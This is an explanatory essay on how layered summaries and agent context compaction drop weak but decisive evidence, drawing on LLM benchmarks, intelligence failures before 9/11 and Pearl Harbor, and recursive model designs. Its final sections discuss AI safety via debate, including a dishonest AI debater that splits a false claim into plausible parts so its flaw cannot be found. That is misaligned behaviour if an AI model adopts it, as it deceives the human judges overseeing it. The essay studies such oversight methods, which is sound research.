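Accuracy depended mainly on how far the supporting facts in the notes outnumbered the decoys. When decoys led by two, Qwen was right 13.5% of the time. It was right 76% of the time when supporting facts led by two, and 96% when they led by four or more. After accounting for this balance, Imel and colleagues detected no further effect from the rule used to produce the notes.

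They also tried something like a quota on HiddenBench, taking one fact from each speaker in turn. It scored 4.6 points lower than keeping the earliest facts, which had been the weakest rule. However, it took each speaker's earliest remaining fact instead of the most useful one, so it is more a test of giving speakers equal shares than of a sensible quota.

Crowding by irrelevant facts lowered scores most when notes were short. The rarest-first rule gives priority to facts that only one agent has, even if they are irrelevant. With notes at 40% of the full length, Qwen scored 13 points lower when only one agent had each irrelevant fact than when every agent had them all. The gap was 5 points at 60% and too small to detect at 80%.

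CrossProfile counts every supporting fact or decoy equally and adds up the scores, so its results are about cumulative evidence. No fact in the benchmark gives meaning to another the way the outage does to batch 41's location. The choices are also much smaller than in a real archive, since a rule has only 12 short facts to choose from and can keep more than half.

Retention rules also can't save facts that nobody shares. When agents talked freely about the HiddenBench tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was right 26% of the time with the full transcript and 36% with no notes. A search for exact wording found that agents had stated only 1.7% of their private facts in full. Asking agents to state their evidence before recommending anything raised Llama's accuracy with the full transcript by 31 points but made no detectable difference for Qwen.

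### Counting one source several times

Keeping more weak signals makes aggregation harder, because the aggregator has to determine which reports are independent. Suppose one former employee tells three colleagues that invoices are missing, and each colleague mentions it in a different file. Three readers each report a fact with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the aggregator treats the reports as independent, it multiplies them to get 8, but the correct ratio is 2 because all three repeat the same piece of evidence. With a 1% prior, the estimated probability of fraud is then 7.5% instead of 2%.

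The error grows quickly with repetition. Ten copies of the same story would count as 1,024 and put the chance of fraud at 91%. A high threshold limits this problem because it drops most rumours along with most weak evidence. A review that lowers the threshold therefore needs to record each claim's original source as well as the report that contains it. Even that may not be enough, since the three files might not mention the employee.

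Language models seem to make a related mistake without multiplying anything. In CrossProfile, each line of the notes began with tags for the agents who had stated the fact. Imel and colleagues had assigned the shared facts to all four agents, so a fact with four tags was no better supported than a fact with one, but the models still gave it more weight. When only the decoys were shared, removing the tags from the complete notes raised accuracy by about 14 points for Qwen, 13 for Llama and 24 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which reached 97%.

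Shuffling the tags while leaving the lines in place also raised accuracy by about 13 points for the two smaller models, so the order of the lines doesn't explain the gain. Hiding all sources isn't a good solution, though, because the aggregator needs to distinguish four people who independently saw missing invoices from four copies of one account.

### The flight schools and the nickname

The best-known argument for keeping and connecting weak signals comes from the attacks of 11 September 2001. *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, describes several reports that looked minor to the people who handled them.

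In July 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote to headquarters about the number of people "of investigative interest" who were attending flight schools in Arizona. He suspected that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to the United States to train, and he recommended contacting the schools and checking visa applications. Headquarters didn't act on the recommendations, and no manager there saw the memo before the September 11 attacks.

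In August, FBI agents in Minneapolis began investigating Zacarias Moussaoui, who knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. The local agent suspected a hijacking plan. The case summary that the FBI sent to other agencies on 4 September left out this assessment and included a comment that Middle Easterners often attended American flight schools. The CIA director had heard about the case in a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but saw no link to al Qaeda.

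Each report would have made the other more worrying, and the warnings of a major attack that senior officials were receiving all summer would have made both more worrying still. According to the Commission, nobody working on these cases connected them with those warnings. The Phoenix memo's author was mainly worried about bombs on aircraft, and the Commission believes that prompt action on the memo would not have uncovered the plot. But it might have led the FBI to take Moussaoui more seriously a month later.

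Another of the Commission's examples is closer to the freezer case. In the spring of 2001, the CIA had information about someone called Mukhtar, who was apparently planning attacks with an al Qaeda lieutenant. In June, it received a report that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, whom it didn't then regard as part of al Qaeda, was recruiting people to go to the United States and carry out attacks for bin Laden. On 28 August, a cable reported that Mohammed's nickname was Mukhtar. This meant that both sets of reports were about the same man, but nobody made the connection. A reader who scored the cable for evidence of an attack would have scored it very low, since a nickname indicates no danger by itself, but an index of names could have linked it to the earlier reports.

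### The hindsight objection

In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) studied why Japan's attack in 1941 surprised the United States, which could read secret Japanese codes. Analysts received the reports that pointed to the attack, which she called signals, among many others that pointed elsewhere, which she called noise. She wrote that it is "much easier after the event to sort the relevant from the irrelevant signals".

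Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House in 2001, told the Commission that warnings of terrorist threats numbered in the tens of thousands and probably the hundreds of thousands. He thought a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among them. If a retention rule had flagged just 1% of 100,000 warnings, analysts would still have had 1,000 to investigate, and hundreds of those might have been false leads as convincing as the Phoenix memo.

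Studying only disasters also makes weak signals look more useful than they are. Grabo observes in *Warning Intelligence* that failures like Pearl Harbor get public attention while successful warnings may go unnoticed. Historians rarely write about weak signals that led to nothing. A hospital therefore can't use a collection of famous failures to estimate how often a stray equipment report will matter.

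*Foresight-and Hindsight*, another chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, quotes Wohlstetter's warning but adds that intelligence agencies had developed methods for this problem since Pearl Harbor. Analysts imagine how an enemy might attack, identify telltale signs of the most dangerous methods, look for those signs, and prepare defences. An indicator chosen in advance doesn't depend on hindsight. The Commission's example, possible terrorists seeking to learn to fly large jets, would have covered both the Phoenix memo and Moussaoui. The Commission found that analysts hadn't regularly applied these methods to al Qaeda, except for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and concluded that the methods "were not really tried".

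This reply is only partly convincing, because the Commission proposed its indicator after the attacks. A list written in 2000 would also have had to cover truck bombs, boats, explosives in luggage and much else. Still, aviation security analysts had already included suicide hijacking in a 1999 paper, although they thought it unlikely. An analyst who took the scenario seriously could have worked out that the hijackers would need a pilot.

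Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, applied Bayesian updating, which revises probabilities as evidence arrives, to the signals before Pearl Harbor. They found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, though people misread it at the time. The probability of any particular attack remained fairly low, but the consequences were so serious that the analysis might still have helped decision makers. However, they built their model knowing that the attack had happened, so it doesn't prove that analysts in 1941 would have chosen the same signals or given them the same weights.

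Their argument does show why a signal can deserve attention long before it is convincing. Copple (2024) similarly argues in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* that planners who wait for certainty may wait too long. How much certainty they need depends on what they would do next. The hospital can check what was in a freezer for much less than it costs to recall a batch. If the check costs $1,000 and missing a spoiled batch costs $100,000, the check is worthwhile whenever there is more than a 1% chance that it will find one. The outage alone puts the chance that batch 41 spoiled at 3.6%, which is far too low to justify a recall but high enough to justify checking what was in freezer 3.

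## Can a later stage go back for what an earlier one dropped?

Checking what was in freezer 3 is easy only if someone can still open the reports. An archive usually still exists after it is summarized, so a later stage can return to it. Some designs reopen only a cited passage, while others let a model search the whole archive.

### Pointers and supporting passages

The simplest design attaches a pointer to each statement in a summary, such as "report 140", and lets the aggregator open that report. If the summary of chunk 14 wrongly put the outage at nine minutes, the aggregator could correct it. But a pointer leads only to text that the summarizer used. Report 140 doesn't state what the freezer held, so opening it wouldn't lead the aggregator to report 12.

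Ou and Lapata tested two Llama 3.1 models on summarizing court files and books with citations. Asking for citations raised scores on AlignScore, which measures consistency with the source, by 1.4 to 9.1 points. But scores fell by 0.9 to 3.4 points on PRISMA, which splits a summary into single facts and compares them with those in an expert's summary. The summaries with citations therefore captured slightly less of what the experts had considered important.

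Ou and Lapata's main proposal goes back to more of the source by giving the model original passages at every merge. They tried three ways to choose the passages: a program that extracts important sentences, a search that uses the summary as its query, and the summary's own citations. The table gives PRISMA scores for the larger Llama model with extracted sentences.

| What the model reads at each merge | Court files | Books |
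|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 48.2 | 42.2 |
| Summaries and source sentences | 49.7 | 45.6 |
| Source sentences only | 42.7 | 23.5 |

Adding source sentences to the summaries helped, but replacing the summaries with them did harm. Quoted passages tend to describe one event at length, which leaves less room for others. Ou and Lapata also manually checked the claims in summaries of one book. They found that 73% were correct when the model had both summaries and source sentences, compared with 59% for ordinary merging.

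This method can't bring back report 12 if the first layer leaves it out of chunk 2's selection, because above that layer the program chooses only from passages that the layer below kept. The search version also looks for passages that resemble the summary, so it is unlikely to pick the report about batch 41 if the summary omits that batch.

### Sending questions back to every chunk

In a second pass, the aggregator reads the first summaries, writes questions about what they leave unanswered, and sends those questions to the readers of all the chunks. Each reader then searches its own chunk again.

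Suppose the first pass of the hospital review keeps only the outage: freezer 3 lost power for nine hours on 12 March. The aggregator asks every reader, "What was in freezer 3 on that date?" The reader of chunk 2 had no reason to mention batch 41 before, but can now answer that the batch was there. The aggregator next asks how long the vaccine lasts without power, and the reader of chunk 27 replies that it spoils after six hours.

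An aggregator could also start the recovery from the spoilage time, by asking whether any freezer was without power for more than six hours. The batch's location is much less useful. An aggregator that knows only where batch 41 was would have no more reason to ask what happened to that freezer than to ask the same about every other batch.

The gain can be very large. With the uneven survival rates used earlier for illustration, all three facts survive two layers only 0.07% of the time. The outage, at 90% per layer, survives 81% of the time. If each of the two follow-up questions then gets the right answer 95% of the time, the aggregator ends up with all three facts

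0.81 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 73%

of the time. Making summarizers better at keeping striking facts did little for a single pass, but it matters a great deal here, because one striking fact is enough to start the search.

If the summaries drop all three facts, nobody asks about the freezer, because nothing singles it out. A partial remedy is to send some questions regardless of what the summaries contain, such as "Which storage units lost power, and for how long?" Someone who knows how vaccines spoil could write that question before the review begins, but would probably not think of every unusual cause.

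Matching facts don't prompt a question the way an outage does. An order for a type X part looks normal, so the aggregator would have to check what arrived for every order in the archive. For cumulative evidence, the aggregator could respond to one surviving sign of fraud by requesting any others, however weak, as long as the readers also report which signs they looked for and didn't find.

Each round of questions requires another reading of the archive. If the hospital's 300 reports average 1,000 tokens, the first pass reads 300,000 tokens and two rounds of questions bring the total to 900,000. The aggregator can save money by sending many questions in one round, but the freezer case needs at least two rounds if the vaccine's name is unknown until batch 41 turns up. An index of names would make each round much cheaper, because a program could send the question about freezer 3 only to chunks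 that mention it.

### Letting a model search the source

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a method that lets a model choose what to reread. A program stores the whole text as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only basic facts about it, such as its length and how it begins. The model then writes code that prints passages, searches for words, or splits the text and sends the pieces to other models with a question. It gets back a shortened printout of the results and writes more code until it has an answer. Because the full text remains available, the model can use what it finds at one step to search again at the next.

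Zhang and colleagues' instructions to the model suggest asking the same question about every chunk, which is a second pass if the question comes from something the model has already found. But in one of their examples, chunk readers are told to answer only if they are confident. Under that instruction, the reader of chunk 2 would not answer if asked whether to recall a batch, but could answer with complete confidence if asked what freezer 3 held.

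Zhang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5, which could send pieces of text to the smaller GPT-5-mini. BrowseComp-Plus consists of research questions whose answers require several of 1,000 documents. Oolong is the counting test described earlier, and Oolong-Pairs is a variant in which the answers are lists of matching pairs of entries. The table gives scores out of 100, with the average cost per question where they reported one.

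| Method | BrowseComp-Plus, 6–11 million tokens | Oolong, 131,000 tokens | Oolong-Pairs, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads the input directly | 0 (input too long) | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Agent that summarizes as it reads | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| Coding agent with the text in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model, no calls to other models | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
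| Recursive model, one level of calls | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| Recursive model, three levels of calls | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

BrowseComp-Plus is the closest of the three to a test of chained facts. The methods that could return to the documents beat the agent that kept only summaries by 17 to 24 points. Part of that gap may come from the models, because Zhang and colleagues used the much weaker GPT-5-nano to write the summaries to save money. With Qwen3-Coder, the summarizing agent scored 38.0 at $8.98 per question. The recursive model scored 44.7 at $0.84 per question with one level of calls and 68.0 at $1.05 with two.

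The coding agent's 94% suggests that access to the source mattered more on this task than recursion did. Recursion made a large difference on Oolong-Pairs, but we can infer little about dropped evidence from that result, because the whole input fitted easily into GPT-5's context window and GPT-5 still scored 0.1 when given all of it. The task was hard because it required a huge number of comparisons, and the question specified which ones to make.

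More levels of calls can also make results worse. Qwen3-Coder's Oolong score fell from 48 with one level to 26 with two, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to coding errors that spread through the calls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which tried to reproduce the method, also found that deeper recursion reduced accuracy and slowed the runs. On a task that only required finding a number hidden in a text, one model answered with physical constants from its training data. Costs also vary widely. Qwen3-Coder made thousands of calls for basic tasks before Zhang and colleagues added a warning to its instructions.

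Training can reduce some of these weaknesses. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained models on short tasks and found that the recursive method carried over to tasks 2 to 64 times longer, while a model that read the input directly improved less. They also trained a 27-billion-parameter model on synthetic data, which raised its scores on a set of hard long-text tasks by an average of 26.9% and halved the number of tokens it used. These results are good evidence that models can learn a way of dividing work and reuse it, but they leave open whether models would learn to look for a connection the question doesn't hint at.

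In the hospital example, a model with access to the source could search for "power" or "temperature" even if no summary mentions an outage, because general knowledge of what ruins vaccines would suggest those terms. It can also go directly from what it finds to the next report. But if the question mentions only recalls, the idea for the first search has to come from that general knowledge or from chance.

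### When an agent summarizes its own history

An AI agent that works for hours faces a similar problem with its own history. Compaction usually shortens that history before the agent knows what it will need later. An agent that saw the storage record in the morning, compacted its history at noon and found the outage in the afternoon could lose batch 41 just as a layered review does.

*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that omission accounted for about 90% of compaction failures in its web-browsing and coding tasks. In one case, an agent had three candidate answers and had partly verified the right one, Tom. The summary listed only the other two, and the agent never returned to Tom. Agents also spent 26% to 44% of their running time waiting for summaries.

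Chen and colleagues let the agent continue with its full history while another model writes the summary. A judge then checks whether the summary contains the facts the agent used in the meantime, and has it corrected if not. This raised accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points and cut running time by up to 39.7%. The check covers only a short period, an average of 2.1 steps on the browsing tasks and 3.7 on the coding tasks. That was enough to catch most of the errors they observed, but it would miss the omission of a storage record that becomes relevant a hundred steps later.

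Lost facts don't explain every failure, though. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries with deleting the oldest history in AppWorld, where agents work with simulated apps and can look up earlier information again. With limits of 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens, deletion did as well as summaries or slightly better. It should have done worse if missing facts were the main problem, since it discards more. Summaries had a clear advantage only at the tightest limit, below 4,000 tokens, where agents completed 72.8% of tasks with summaries and 42.2% with deletion. Agents did worse with either method than with their full history.

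Min and colleagues then gave the agent its history in different forms at the same point in a task and compared what it did next. Near the end of a task, with a limit of 2,000 tokens, it correctly stopped in 45% of samples with a summary, 67% with the full history and 77% with only the most recent history. With summaries, the agent also made more blocked calls and repeated work it had already done. The summaries seem to have made it harder for the agent to tell where it was in the task, even when it could recover the facts. Min and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of missing information, distorted information and poor use of what remained.

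Their result is compatible with Chen and colleagues' 90%. Omissions do less damage in AppWorld because the information remains available. In Chen and colleagues' example, the agent had no reason to look again for what it had lost. The hospital would need to worry about both availability and whether the aggregator has a reason to look, because an aggregator may have every fact and still not recognize which question remains open.

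Summaries can also do harm by adding things. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, traced 35 failed AppWorld runs and found that in 29 of them, the action that caused the failure followed a specific entry in a summary. The apps' output didn't support 22 of those entries and contradicted three. For example, a user asked an agent to send a friend film titles that matched the friend's request. The summary reduced this to sending the list, and the agent sent every title, including some the friend hadn't asked for.

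Source-judged compaction splits each summary into entries and uses a separate model to check whether each entry contains information from the apps' output or the previous summary. It deletes the entries that don't. Across two benchmarks and two models, this raised the share of tasks the agent completed in all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9%.

Source-judged compaction can only delete, so it can't restore batch 41. The judge might even reject "Check what was in the freezer", the one entry that would lead to the storage record, because it is a plan that no source states. "Freezer 3 lost power for nine hours; contents not stated" would be safer because it includes a sourced fact as well as an open question.

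A simpler safeguard is to save the complete history outside the context window and let the agent search it. *You don't need long context* illustrates this with an agent that records coin tosses. A fixed-length summary must eventually lose some results, for the same reason that a short message can't contain the answer to every possible lookup. If the system saves every message, the agent can look up any toss.

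The paper argues this point without testing it directly, though its experiments cover related setups. On FRAMES, whose questions each require 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles, frequent compaction reduced accuracy by 1.3 to 3.7 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and by 1.5 to 3.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The losses were probably small because the agents could reopen the articles. Accuracy fell at all four context limits for both models, whereas on most of the paper's other long tasks some results improved and others worsened. This fits the idea that scattered evidence is harder to summarize safely.

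The paper's tests of selective reading were more encouraging. On LOONG, which spreads evidence over several complete reports, legal cases or papers, Opus 4.5 averaged 80.2 when it searched the files, compared with 70.1 when it read everything at once. At list prices, the cost of the whole test fell from about $1,370 to $500. But the agents usually began by searching for names or terms in the question, and the hospital's question doesn't include the useful ones.

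### Debate before a judge

Sometimes the reader who makes the decision has no time to search. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei propose that two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes because it is trying to win. The judge needs to follow only the arguments the debaters raise, which could cover a tiny part of the material.

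Suppose both debaters have read all 300 hospital reports. The one who favours a recall quotes three lines, about the batch's location, the outage and the six-hour limit, which the judge can check in a minute. The opponent might reply with a fourth line recording that staff moved batch 41 to another freezer on 11 March. The judge gets the decisive combination and the best evidence against it without reading the other reports.

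Finding the combination is much harder than checking it, since 300 reports form about 4.5 million groups of three. Debate rewards the side that finds the right group, but the debaters still have to search for it. If both have only the 30 chunk summaries, then like the aggregator, they can't tell the hospital that must recall batch 41 from the one that needn't.

A verdict against a recall is also harder to support. A debater can prove that three damning reports exist by quoting them, but no short quotation can prove that an archive contains no such group. If the debater arguing for a recall finds none, the judge has to take that as evidence that none exists, which is reasonable only if that debater could search the archive and was good at it.

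Irving and his co-authors tested this kind of advantage using a program trained to identify handwritten digits from a few pixels as the judge, and debaters who could see the whole image. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six. A single pixel is weak evidence of which digit is shown, so the result supports the idea that a debater who sees everything can select evidence that works in combination. However, the debaters couldn't lie about a pixel's value, and an image contains far less to search than a hospital archive.

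They also proved a more general result. A judge who hears only one side and can check its argument efficiently can settle the problems in the class NP, where a right answer has a short proof. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle the problems in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is a much larger class and which includes working out who wins certain long games. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and real debaters may miss the winning move.

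### Can a stable verdict rest on weak evidence?

Because real debaters have limits, a dishonest one can break a false claim into so many plausible parts that an honest opponent knows something is wrong but can't find the faulty part. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses arguments whose flaws are hard to locate. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one and argues that its probability is too high or too low. The process repeats on that claim until it reaches one simple enough for the judge to check. An estimator that can't find the flaw can still lower its probabilities slightly across the smaller claims. To challenge these estimates, the prover has to identify a specific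 one that is wrong, which is difficult if it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

They prove that an honest debater can win without needing much more computing power than its opponent, if certain stability assumptions hold. Roughly, there must be an argument for the right answer whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its parts are slightly wrong. The theorem is about the rules of the debate and doesn't establish that trained models would play well or that people's questions usually have stable arguments.

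The freezer case seems to meet the condition. Its three parts are nearly certain once someone has the reports, and the recall is right if all three are true. If each part is 99% likely, the chance that all three are true is about 97%.

The auditor's eight signs of fraud can fail it. Suppose the prover makes each part a verdict on one file: "judging by this file alone, the company is fraudulent". The correct probability for each is about 2%, and together they imply a 72% chance of fraud. The combined probability falls below 1% if every estimate is one percentage point too low, and rises to about 99% if every estimate is one point too high. The overall verdict therefore depends on differences so small that the estimator can hardly be expected to get them right.

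In a more stable breakdown, the prover could claim that each file contains a particular irregularity, which someone can check by opening the file. If each irregularity has a 99% chance of being real and a mistaken one counts as no evidence, the average chance of fraud is still about 71%. But the debaters must also agree on how strongly each irregularity points to fraud, and small errors in the same direction still compound. Returning to the files can settle whether the irregularities exist, but it may not settle how much each should count.
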